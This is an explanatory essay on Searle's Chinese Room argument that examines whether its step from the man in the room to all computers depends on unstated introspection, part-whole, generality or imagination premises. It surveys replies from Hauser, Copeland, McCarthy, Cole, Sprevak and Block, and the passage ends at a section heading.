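# Does Searle's Chinese Room argument rest on an unstated premise?

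## The thought experiment and the terms of the dispute

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer can understand language just by running a program. John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), a paper in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a computer program by hand. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

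The journal printed 27 comments alongside the article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the continuing effort to refute Searle, and philosophers still disagree about whether the argument succeeds. One complaint is that the inference from the man to the computer needs a premise Searle never stated. Some critics go further and say that the premise is only his failure to imagine how such a set-up could understand anything. To judge that complaint, readers need Searle's original scenario and a few terms.

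### A program that answered questions about restaurants

In the 1970s Roger Schank, an artificial intelligence researcher at Yale, and his colleagues wrote a program called SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). It took a short story about eating out as input and printed answers to questions about the story. Lehnert's 1975 paper *What Makes Sam Run?* gives an example. John goes to a restaurant, where a hostess seats him and hands him a menu. A waiter comes over, and John orders lobster. The service is quick, and John leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster."

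The story doesn't describe John eating. He orders, somebody serves him, and the next event is the tip. Human readers fill that gap without noticing it. SAM filled it with a *script*, which Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, also from 1975, defines as a fixed causal chain of events that normally happen in a familiar situation. His restaurant script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, exiting). Each scene lists its standard actions in a code of basic act types, including INGEST for eating and ATRANS for handing over something such as a menu or a tip. The program matched the story's sentences to places in the script and treated the standard actions in between as having happened too. Eating comes between being served and tipping, so SAM treated John as having eaten the lobster he ordered. When asked whether John enjoyed it, SAM answered "Probably."

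The Yale group readily called this understanding. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, describe SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schank writing in 1978 that SAM understands stories in the areas it has knowledge about. But Schank took understanding to be fitting new information into an already organised view of the world. If that is all the word means, it is fairly reasonable to apply it to SAM, since the program did something very like that with the story of John and his lobster.

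Searle used "understand" in the ordinary sense, in which a person understands a story in her own language. He was arguing against anyone who thought a program like SAM gave a computer that kind of understanding. He chose Schank's work because he knew it better than its rivals, and said in a note that he was not claiming Schank himself was committed to the views under attack.

### Inside the room

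Searle proposes testing any theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked as all minds do according to the theory. He therefore puts himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, along with rules for matching it with the first. The rules are in English, which he understands as a native speaker, and he can apply them by identifying the Chinese symbols by their shapes alone. Finally, he receives a third batch with more English rules, which he follows to match the new symbols with the two earlier batches and hand back certain Chinese symbols.

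Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call what he hands back "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program". These names correspond to the parts of Schank's program. For SAM, the script would be the stock of restaurant knowledge, the story would be the one about John and his lobster, and one of the questions would be what John ate.

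After a while the man gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. Searle thus grants his opponents a program that performs as well as they could wish, far better than SAM, which could answer only a few questions about stock situations. He also insists that his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. He says the same reasoning would apply to two earlier language programs, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, and to any computer simulation of human mental life. It is open to question whether one man with one rule book can stand in for all of these, and at this point in the article Searle has only asserted that he can.

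The thought experiment has another part, which Searle's compact 1999 version leaves out. The people outside also give the man stories and questions in English, which he answers as anybody would. To them, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But when he reads in English about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger came burned to a crisp, he knows that the story is about a hamburger and can work out that nobody ate it. In Chinese he knows only which shapes go with which. The English stories work like the control in an experiment. Since his behaviour is equally good in both languages, good behaviour can't be what separates understanding from not understanding. Searle argues that having the program can't supply understanding either, since the man has the whole program for Chinese and still understands no Chinese.

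The idea that a person with a rule book can act as a computer is older than Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. The person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the paper are chess moves. If all that matters is that the program's steps are carried out, a person can do this as well as a circuit, though far more slowly. In Searle's thought experiment, this person is "the man in the room". The man, his rule book, his stored symbols and his working notes together make up "the system", and much of the later argument is about the difference between the man and the system.

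### What Searle attacks and what he grants

Searle distinguishes two views of how computers relate to minds. *Weak AI* is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. He does not object to it. *Strong AI* is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, and literally understands and has other mental states. Searle also attributes to strong AI the claim that such programs explain how human beings understand, but the dispute has mostly been about whether the computer itself has a mind.

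"Strong" in "strong AI" refers to the claim that a machine understands, not to how powerful the machine is. An engineer could build a program that outdid every human at every task and still accept only the weak AI position, as long as she did not claim that the program understood what it was doing.

Searle's argument denies that something could think or understand *solely* because it is a computer running the right program. It has little to do with the popular question of whether machines can think. Searle agrees that they can, because he counts human beings as machines that think. He also agrees that a machine people built could think, if its builders reproduced whatever it is about brains that produces thought. An artificial nervous system close enough to ours would do it, and whether some quite different chemistry could too is, he says, an empirical question. He even agrees that a digital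 computer could think, because he counts anything as a digital computer if it can correctly be described as running a program, and brains can be described that way.

Searle also grants that computers can behave intelligently. His scenario depends on this, since the room's answers are as good as anybody's. By stipulation, the room would pass the Turing test. Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in written conversation. Searle writes that if we came across a robot that behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing else about it. He thinks we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. So even an impressive performance by a machine doesn't contradict anything he said.

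Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agrees, but says that this makes no difference to his argument. He understands stories in English, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. His car and his adding machine understand nothing. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but Searle takes this to be a figure of speech, which comes naturally because we build tools to serve our own purposes. If Schank's computer understood stories only in the sense in which the door knows when to open, there would be nothing to argue about. Searle claims that the computer does not understand the story at all in the sense in which a human reader does.

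### Syntax, semantics, intentionality and functionalism

In this debate, *syntax* means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. Searle usually says "formal", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* treats as the same thing. For example, SAM's code for eating is INGEST. If a programmer replaced INGEST with QX7 throughout the program, SAM would print the same answers. The label INGEST reminds the programmer of eating, but the program works as long as the same label appears in the right places.

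*Semantics* is what symbols or thoughts mean. The word "hamburger" means hamburgers, and someone who knows this knows what the man in the story was angry about. Searle's diagnosis is that the computer has "a syntax but no semantics".

*Intentionality*, as a technical term, is the property of being about something, and has no special connection with intending to do things. Wanting chocolate has intentionality because the want is about chocolate, while a vague anxiety about nothing in particular has none. A shopping list with "chocolate" on it is also about chocolate, but only because people write and read it that way. Searle calls the want's intentionality *intrinsic*, because it belongs to the state itself, and the list's *derived*, because it comes from whoever interprets the list. He thinks that any meaning we find in a computer's output is derived, because its programmers and users supply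 it.

Searle's argument threatens *functionalism* more than any other theory of mind. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever material it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to being a door stop. A rubber wedge, a brick and a fat dictionary are all door stops if they hold the door open. Similarly, a creature with no neurons could be in pain if something inside it did the job that pain does in us. Many functionalists think that this job is processing information, which is what computers do. That view leads easily to strong AI, and it bears directly on the Chinese Room. If understanding takes only the right processing, and a man with a rule book does that processing, then something in the room seems to understand Chinese. Those who make what Searle calls the Systems Reply accept this conclusion and say that the whole system understands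 Chinese, not the man.

### What an unstated premise is

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Take this one:

- The kitchen light is off.
- So nobody is in the kitchen.

People often infer that nobody is in the kitchen because the light is off. The argument isn't valid, because somebody could be sitting there in the dark. Anyone who relies on it has a further, unstated belief, probably that the light is on whenever somebody is in the kitchen. Adding that belief as a second premise makes the argument valid, but it may still be unsound. Late at night, in a household that doesn't sit around in the dark, the added premise is likely to be true and the argument is a good one. At noon the premise is false and the argument is worthless. The light is off in both cases, so the difference comes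 from the unstated premise.

Unstated premises are a little too easy to find, though. *Any* argument becomes valid if one adds "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion", but adding this only amounts to claiming that the argument works. There will usually be several candidates, too. The speaker may believe only that the light is on whenever somebody is in the kitchen *at this hour*, and then it would be unfair to refute them by pointing out what happens at noon. So a critic who alleges a hidden premise has to show that the argument fails without it, and also that no weaker and more believable premise would have been enough.

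Now put Searle's argument in the same form:

- The man in the room runs the program and understands no Chinese.
- So no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

Searle's argument moves from a premise about one man to a conclusion about every possible computer. He connects the two by writing that a computer running the program "has nothing more than I have" in the case where he understands nothing. His defenders think that this, properly spelled out, is all the argument needs. His critics think it hides a further assumption, but they disagree about which one. It might concern what the man would notice in himself, how a whole relates to its parts, or how much one program can show about all the others. On the least charitable reading, the assumption is that whatever we can't imagine amounting to understanding doesn't amount to it. The dispute is over which premise links the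 man to the machine, and whether that premise is anything more than an inability to imagine the alternative.

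## The 1980 argument, step by step

In the 1980 article, Searle gets from the man to the computer in a few lines. He finds it "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories, and adds that Schank's computer understands nothing either, for the same reasons. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The man in the room runs a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker could.
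2. The man understands no Chinese.
3. So nothing in the room understands Chinese.
4. So no computer understands anything merely by running a program, whatever the program is.

Searle stipulates that the man runs the program, but each later step needs a further premise. His evidence that the man understands no Chinese is how things seem to the man, so Searle needs the *introspection premise*: if the man understood Chinese, he would know that he did. Getting from the man to everything else in the room requires the *part-whole premise*: if the man doesn't understand Chinese, then neither the system he belongs to nor anything realised within him does. ("Realised within him" covers the possibility that a second mind is running on the man's brain, which matters a good deal, though it sounds far-fetched.) Getting from one room to all computers requires the *generality premise*: what holds of the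 man running this program holds of any computer running any program.

With these premises added, the argument is valid. Calling all of them unstated is a little unfair, since Searle asserts something close to the generality premise in the original passage and something close to the part-whole premise when critics press him. But he doesn't argue for them at any length.

A shorter version of the argument seems to need none of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a view by showing that something false follows from it. Let C be a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and let a computing system be anything, human or otherwise, that can run a program. Then:

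- If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any computing system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
- I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
- So strong AI is false.

This looks airtight. The first line is about *every* system that runs C, and a single exception refutes it. The man is that exception, so nobody has to generalise from him to other machines.

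But he is an exception only if he is the system that runs C. Suppose the system is instead the man plus the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Then strong AI implies that this whole assembly understands Chinese, but it implies nothing about the man alone, just as it implies nothing about a processor removed from its computer. So the two-premise version is valid only if the system in the first line is the man, which many of Searle's critics deny. The encyclopedia entry stresses the importance of specifying which thing is supposed to understand, and notes that Schank himself wavered. The title of his 1978 paper attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program.

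The short version also needs an assumption about programs. Defenders of strong AI claim that *some* program would give a computer understanding, and they don't claim to know which. To refute them, Searle has to show that whichever program they propose, the man could run it and stay ignorant. If there were a single program that the man couldn't run, that might be the one that works. (Some philosophers have since rewritten the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, which makes this "could" explicit.)

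### What the man can tell about himself

In *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), the philosopher Larry Hauser objects to Searle's first claim about the man. Searle goes from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", but Hauser replies that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it.

Someone who doesn't understand Chinese normally feels lost when she hears it and can't answer questions in it. In Searle's scenario, the man feels lost but his answers are perfect. It isn't obvious that the feeling should outweigh the answers, since psychologists from Freud to Chomsky have posited mental states that people don't notice in themselves. Neither a behaviourist, who goes by what people do, nor a functionalist would let the man's own report settle the matter. Hauser therefore thinks that anyone who does let it settle the matter has already rejected both positions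 before the experiment starts. In a later paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, he compares Searle with Descartes, who could clearly imagine existing without his body and wrongly concluded that he could exist without it.

Searle denied that he was relying on a feeling. In a passage from 1988 that Hauser quotes, he says the story reminds us of a "conceptual truth", that manipulating the elements of a language by their form is different from understanding it. By then he had made this an axiom of a more formal argument. But two different things can occur together, as when someone hums while walking. So the fact that the man handles symbols by shape doesn't settle whether he also understands them.

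Searle's own scenario offers a better defence of his argument. The man's failure to understand Chinese shows in what he can't do, as well as in how he feels. If someone asks him in English what the last story was about, he can't say. If someone passes him a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, he will look up a reply that expresses alarm, post it through the slot and stay in his chair. He can't translate a single word or pick out a hamburger when somebody asks for one in Chinese. Anybody could check these facts, and they matter to functionalists, who define understanding by what it does.

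Searle can replace the introspection premise with a weaker one, perhaps that a man who understands a story can do something with what it says beyond following the rule book. That's much easier to believe than the claim that people always know what they understand, and it still gives Searle his second step. Somebody could insist that the man has an understanding of Chinese that never affects what he says in English, what he believes or when he leaves a burning building, but then it's unclear why anyone would call that understanding his.

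A different worry is that the man would pick up Chinese. Hauser suspects that anyone who could memorise and run such a program would come to see what the symbols meant. The computer scientist Robert Damper is somewhat sympathetic. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* (2004), he recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. He borrows a question from Schank's colleague Robert Abelson, who asked in his 1980 comment on Searle when a person goes from merely manipulating rules to really understanding.

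Damper himself points out a difference between the cases. A teacher was encouraging him to engage with the problems, whereas the man in the room has no contact with the people outside and doesn't even know that he is answering questions. Even if the man did work out the language over the years by noticing patterns, as a codebreaker might, that would do little to support strong AI. He would have learned Chinese by thinking about the symbols in addition to running the program, and the dispute is over what running the program does by itself.

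Searle's second step therefore looks fairly safe. But the burning building raises a problem for the next step. The man posted a reply about the fire without knowing there was one. If we use what somebody can say as evidence about understanding, as the defence of Searle just did, then we also have to ask what his reply is evidence of.

### From the man to the room

The most common answer is the Systems Reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley before he published. According to this reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processing unit, which carries out instructions one after another. Nobody in artificial intelligence ever claimed that this component understood stories.

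The logical point behind the reply doesn't depend on any view about minds. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. If Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it doesn't follow that his company never has. Likewise, if Bill doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that a system with Bill in it doesn't understand Chinese.

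The philosopher Jack Copeland makes the same complaint with an example about taxes. He calls the man in the room Clerk. As Damper recounts, Copeland says you might as well argue that Clerk's organisation has no taxable assets in Japan because Clerk has none. Copeland claims only that Searle hasn't shown that the room doesn't understand Chinese, not that it does.

Damper objects that an organisation can own assets because company law created it to stand in for a person, and nothing like that is true of the room. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Copeland, who needs only one case where the same pattern of reasoning leads from a truth to a falsehood, whether or not that case resembles the room in other ways. However, the tax example can't show that the pattern fails for *understanding*. Many properties do carry over from a part to the whole. For example, if one page of a book is in Portuguese,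 the book is at least partly in Portuguese. Maybe understanding carries over in the direction Searle needs, so that a system can't have it unless the person inside has it. But that is a substantive claim about understanding, and Searle needs to give a reason to believe it.

Searle's first response to the Systems Reply is more scorn than reasoning. He says he is embarrassed to answer it, and that he finds it hard to imagine how anyone outside the grip of an ideology could believe that a person *and some bits of paper* understand Chinese when the person doesn't. Critics have remarks like this in mind when they attribute to him the imagination premise, that if we can't imagine how a process could amount to understanding, then it doesn't. But his response goes beyond these remarks.

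### Memorising the rule book

Searle imagines that the man memorises the rules and the stored symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The man can now leave the room and work outdoors, and the whole system is inside him. Searle argues that the man still understands no Chinese, and that neither does the system, "because the system is just a part of him."

This clever move removes the paper, so no one can now claim that the paper makes the difference. Because the man has apparently become the whole of what runs C, the move also seems to repair the two-premise version of the argument. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist and one of Searle's most persistent defenders on this point, considers the move decisive.

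But the memorising reverses which is the part and which is the whole. When the man was sitting in the room, he was part of the system, and Searle had to argue from the ignorance of a part to the ignorance of the whole. After the memorising, the system is part of the man, and Searle has to argue from the ignorance of the whole man to the ignorance of something in him. That requires a new principle, which Copeland states as "if you can't do X, then no part of you can do X."

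Copeland thinks the principle is false, and his counterexample is catching a ball. On some accounts, part of your brain has to solve tensor equations (a kind of equation that relates quantities in several dimensions) to get your hand to the right place at the right moment. If so, part of you solves them whenever you play cricket, even if you can't solve them yourself or have never heard of them. In a more lurid version, fanatical AI researchers take over a region of somebody's brain and use it to solve such equations without the person knowing. Damper finds this wildly implausible, and Harnad calls inventions of this sort "heroics". But the principle is a claim about what *can't* happen, so even an outlandish counterexample refutes it if the example is possible.

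Searle could make a better reply, that solving equations may be a poor model for understanding. A pocket calculator can solve equations, and Searle would say that it understands nothing. So perhaps a part of a person can calculate things that the person can't, but can't understand anything that the person doesn't. The cricket example would then no longer count against the memorising answer. It would also mean that Searle was relying all along on a special principle about understanding, rather than on the general point that the system is a part of the man.

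Searle also uses the word "part" loosely, switching between saying that the system is *in* the man and saying that it is *part of* him. A baby in the womb can be asleep while its mother is awake. Whether or not the baby is part of her, we can't infer from its location which of her mental states it shares. Searle could fairly answer that the baby has its own brain, while the Chinese-answering system has to use the man's. The question then is whether two minds could use one brain.

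### Dr. Jekyll understands Chinese, Mr. Hyde doesn't

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", saw this at once. His *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a note in a file dated April of that year, names the two parties after Robert Louis Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde. Mr. Hyde is the man who memorised the rules, and Dr. Jekyll is the process he carries out in his head, which conducts the written conversation in Chinese. Everybody agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy says that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

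McCarthy then notes a limit to his comparison. In Stevenson's story the two characters seem to take turns with one body, whereas in Searle's, Hyde is *interpreting* a program that specifies Jekyll. In programming, an interpreter reads another program's instructions and carries them out. It doesn't need to have the other program's abilities or any information about its purpose. In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger Zinbiel gives the example of a Windows computer running an emulator, which imitates an Android phone in software. The Windows machine carries out everything the imitation phone does, yet the two differ in what they can run.

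Searle anticipates the objection that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He answers that the two are "not even remotely alike". He says the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

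Searle says the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but that is how Chinese looks to the man. His next sentence begins "All he knows", as though the subsystem were the man. If you asked the subsystem in Chinese what it knows about hamburgers, by stipulation you'd get as good an answer as any native speaker would give. Searle would object that the answer proves nothing, because whether good answers are enough for understanding is the point in dispute. That's fair, but the man's view of the symbols doesn't prove anything about the subsystem either.

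Searle asks what reason anybody could have to believe in the second subsystem, other than that the man has a program and gives the right output. If that is enough, he argues, then the stomach should understand things too, because at some level of description it processes information and runs any number of programs. It doesn't help to reply that a stomach takes in food rather than information, he says, because the Chinese isn't information to the man either.

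Defenders of strong AI can reply that they never said just any program would do. Nobody's stomach runs a program that can discuss a story about a hamburger. The complaint about motive is harder to answer. Searle is right that no one has established that Jekyll exists. If the question is whether we should believe strong AI, its defenders have to give us some reason to think that Jekyll understands. But Searle set out to show that strong AI is *false*, and for that he needs a reason to think that Jekyll doesn't understand.

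### One room, two sets of memories

In 1980, Marvin Minsky, and Aaron Sloman with Monica Croucher, gave replies similar in spirit to McCarthy's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that grew out of them the Virtual Mind Reply. According to the Systems Reply, the whole assembly of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, whereas on the Virtual Mind Reply, running the program may create somebody who understands Chinese and is neither the man nor the assembly. A rough analogy is a computer game character, who may be brave and good with a sword even though the console running the game is neither.

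The philosopher David Cole has the best argument for distinguishing the two. He starts by noting that Searle tells us little about the conversation. To match a native speaker, a program would have to answer not only questions about what some third person did in a restaurant, but also questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be about the man's height or breakfast, because he doesn't know that anyone has asked, and nothing about his life influences the reply.

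Suppose the program also answers questions in Korean, using a different store of memories. To add some details to Cole's example, suppose the Chinese answers come from someone who says she grew up in Chengdu, is a retired nurse, had rice porridge this morning and doesn't know any Korean. The Korean answers come from someone who says he is a student in Busan, skipped breakfast and doesn't know any Chinese. The man in the room is from Ohio and had toast. He produces both sets of answers using the same rule book and the same pile of paper.

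Suppose running this program creates real understanding in someone. The nurse and the student are different people, since she doesn't know Korean and he does. If both were the system, they would be the same person. So at most one of them can be the system, and since nothing favours either, the sensible conclusion is that neither is. The same reasoning applies to the man, who is also just one thing and knows neither language. Any understanding therefore belongs to somebody who is neither the man nor the system as a whole.

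Searle's side can fairly challenge that "if". A novelist can write consistent letters from a nurse in Chengdu and a student in Busan, and nobody thinks that two extra people exist (though the novelist, unlike the man, understands the letters). Two sets of consistent answers are evidence of two minds only if consistent answers are evidence of minds in the first place. So Cole's room doesn't show that anything understands Chinese, but it still poses a serious problem for Searle, because we would expect the man to be ignorant of Chinese even if someone else there understood it. An observation that we'd expect whether or not a theory is true can't count against the theory. Tim Maudlin, who discussed the argument in a 1989 paper about computation and consciousness, says that Searle has done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", that is, separate minds in the same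 place at the same time. Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered this criticism.

Zinbiel offers an explanation for why the man's ignorance feels so decisive. Suppose the room has two slots, one for English and one for Chinese. Notes in Chinese go through the rule book, while the man answers notes in English himself. If someone then asks through the English slot, after a long exchange in Chinese about a burger story, whether he knows what the conversation was about, he'll say he has no idea. If they ask the same question in Chinese through the other slot, the reply will be "Of course I know."

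Searle's article is, in effect, a long question in English about what the room understands. If you passed it through the English slot, the man would reach a verdict by his own thinking, without using the rule book. A reader of the article also judges from the man's position. She imagines herself in the room, finds that she wouldn't understand the symbols, and takes this as a finding about the program. But it is a finding about the man, whom Zinbiel calls a false proxy for the room.

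You can test this by changing the man and keeping the room the same. Suppose he has brain damage so severe that he forgets each rule as soon as he has applied it. As long as he still follows the rules correctly, the conversation in Chinese goes on exactly as before, and nobody would care what *he* thought about it. A reader's comment under the essay suggests replacing him with a man who speaks fluent Chinese. If this man sticks to the rule book, the room behaves just as it did. He understands every word, but no one would take that as proof that the program understands anything. If his understanding doesn't count in the program's favour, it's hard to see how the first man's ignorance of Chinese can count against it.

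Zinbiel thinks that all this leaves the argument without merit. That goes too far if it means that the room understands, since showing that the man's report is unreliable doesn't show that the room understands. The same points do cast doubt on the part-whole premise, which amounts to a claim that the man can reliably report on everything the program might bring about.

Searle's defenders have mostly answered that the alternative is too extravagant to take seriously. Harnad defended the argument against the Systems Reply in a 1989 paper, and later accused critics of making up one ad hoc story after another. They first said that the room understood, and when Searle got rid of the room, they said that a different arrangement of parts inside him did. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objects along similar lines. He imagines the room scaled up to the size of India, with its people doing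 the processing, and finds it very implausible that following rules could produce a disembodied understanding that doesn't "impinge in any way" on the consciousness of the person following them.

Both of them have a point. People don't usually find a second mind in somebody's head, and a theory that requires one needs to justify it. But the detachment Penrose describes may not be surprising. Cole once imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew about its own firings. The neurons would find it implausible that releasing chemicals added up to someone who understood English, since their work wouldn't affect their consciousness in the right way. Yet Cole understands English. If his neurons happened to think in Chinese, it wouldn't follow that he thought in Chinese too.

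Harnad also concedes that the Chinese Room Argument "is not a proof", though he writes that this is all his opponents' speculations show. Damper remarks drily that the opponents would heartily agree. The concession is bigger than it looks, because if the argument isn't a proof, the step from the man to the room is a judgment about what is plausible, and people who start out with different views of the mind will judge it differently. A functionalist already believes that simple parts, none of which understands anything, can be organised into someone who does, and that she is an example herself.

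### From one room to every computer

Even if Searle is right that nothing in the room understands Chinese, he still has to extend that conclusion to every computer and every program. In 1980 he remarked that the computer has nothing more than he has, and in 1999 he put this more carefully: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have."

"Qua computer" means considered only as a computer. Real computers have things the man lacks, such as silicon chips and enormous speed. But Searle's opponents hold that the right program is enough on any hardware, so they can't object that he chose the wrong hardware. This is a strong reply as far as differences between machines go. Searle doesn't have to argue for that part of the generality premise, because his opponents already believe it.

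The short paper *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* objects that the counterpart of a computer running the program is the room with the man in it, not the man alone. A computer with its program loaded has the rules and data in its memory, whereas the man has to look them up in the rule book and on the shelves. So in the original set-up, the computer has something the man lacks, contrary to Searle's claim. That claim becomes true once the man has memorised everything, but this brings back the question of what else might be realised in him.

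For different programs, Searle says that whatever formal principles you put into a computer, a human being will be able to follow them without understanding anything. Hauser doubts that a human being could follow even one program of the required sort. On paper, the man would be far too slow to keep up a conversation. In his head, he would be faster but would make mistakes, and sooner or later the program would crash or produce garbage. Hauser is surely right about human beings, but his point is weaker as an objection to Searle, for a reason he gives in one of his own notes. If somebody claims that running a program *guarantees* understanding under any conceivable circumstances, a merely conceivable man who never makes mistakes is enough to refute the claim, so we can let Searle assume one.

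According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, argued in 1991 that the man doesn't run the program at all, because in a genuine machine one symbol directly causes the next, with no person in between who reads a rule and decides to obey it. Searle replied that of all the "zillions" of criticisms this was perhaps the most desperate, since it implies that a man who deliberately carries out the steps of a program thereby fails to carry them out. Fodor's objection also creates a problem for his own side. If putting a careful person in the causal chain prevents the program from running, functionalists need to explain which other substitutes would prevent it too.

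Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, argues that Searle relies on the Church-Turing thesis. Roughly, the thesis is that a very simple idealised machine can compute anything that any step-by-step method can compute. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough patience can do whatever that machine does. Sprevak thinks that the man in the room still can't run every program, and that these two claims don't imply that he can.

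However, different programs can compute the same answers. For example, you can alphabetize a stack of exam papers by going through it again and again, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, or by splitting it in half, sorting each half and then merging them. The Church-Turing thesis is about which results can be computed, and matching the results won't satisfy a functionalist who thinks that understanding depends on *how* a system gets them.

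The man could follow either of those methods. But a program could be written for a thousand processors that all act at the same moment and constantly affect one another. The man could produce the same output by doing the thousand jobs one at a time and keeping notes. It is unclear whether he would then be running the original program or a different one that imitates it. If it's a different one, his lack of understanding is evidence only about the imitation. Someone could then accept everything Searle says about the room and still believe that the original program, on the machine it was written for, would understand.

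Sprevak accepts Searle's claim that there is no understanding of any kind in the room, which makes him an unusual critic, as Filipovic (2017) notes in *Chinese room and program identity*. His objection doesn't depend on a hidden second mind or on doubts about introspection. He concludes only that Searle's argument is consistent with the view that understanding consists in running a program, as long as the room can't run that program.

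Searle could try to fix this by building a different room for each program, and he did something similar. When critics proposed a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, he gave the man a network of water pipes, with a valve for every connection between neurons. When Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested many agents working in parallel, he replaced the man with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few rules. In both cases he found it obvious that nothing understood Chinese.

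But the repair loses evidence that the original story had. In that story, one person carried out the whole program, and you could imagine *being* that person and discovering that you understood nothing. You can't do that with the gymnasium, because each person there carries out only a small part of the program. You can't do it with the water pipes either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the man there is only helping the water along, and that the verdict depends on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things. The more closely Searle's set-up matches an arbitrary program, the less it matters what the man knows, and the more the argument depends on inferring that the whole understands nothing because its parts don't.

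## The charge of failed imagination, 1980 to 1991

The man in the room can report that he understands no Chinese. Nobody can give that report on behalf of a network of water pipes, so if we feel sure that the pipes understand nothing, our confidence must come from somewhere else. Searle's critics have often said that it comes from a failure of imagination. People use that phrase for at least three different complaints:

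- Our hunches about strange systems are a poor guide to whether those systems think.
- Readers don't imagine what Searle asks them to imagine, a program good enough for any conversation at all.
- Searle reasons from "I can't imagine how this could understand" to "this can't understand".

You could accept any one of these complaints and reject the others. Searle may have pictured the program accurately and still had a worthless hunch about it. Or hunches may be fine when people picture the right thing, and he pictured the wrong one. Only the complaint about his reasoning includes the claim that he relies on the imagination premise.

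### Hunches about strange systems

In a comment published with Searle's article in 1980, Ned Block objected that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An intuition here is a judgment that seems right before anyone has argued for it. Block said that we can and sometimes should overrule such judgments, and that we may have to revise our concept of understanding if some computer-driven robots turn out to belong to the same natural kind as we do.

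A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anybody has noticed it. People used to count whales as fish because whales live in the sea and look like fish. Biologists then found that whales have more in common with cows, so it made sense to change what "fish" covered, even though the old classification felt right. Block thinks the word "understand" might need a similar revision.

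Block was willing to use thought experiments about strange systems, and had proposed a famous one in 1978, in which every citizen of China has a telephone and a list of numbers. When someone's phone rings, he calls everybody on his list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it copies the pattern of neurons firing in a person in pain. Block asked whether it was plausible that the population as a whole would be in pain, although no citizen was. Lawrence Davis had described a similar case in 1974, a giant robot whose pain system consisted of telephone lines and offices full of staff. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

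Block had himself appealed to an intuition about a telephone network, so he presumably gave such intuitions some weight. But he thought other considerations could outweigh them, and it's hard to disagree.

Block's complaint applies only to Searle's judgments about strange systems. The man's failure to understand Chinese isn't strange, because people fail to understand foreign languages all the time and everybody knows what it's like. But nobody has ever met a thing composed of a man, a rule book and a great deal of paper, or a brain built out of plumbing. Even for those systems, the complaint only lowers our confidence in Searle's judgments. The encyclopedia mentions a science fiction story, which the psychologist Steven Pinker likes to cite, about aliens who can't believe that human beings think, because our heads are full of meat. The aliens are wrong, but they couldn't infer from that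 mistake whether a network of water pipes could think.

### "A few slips of paper"

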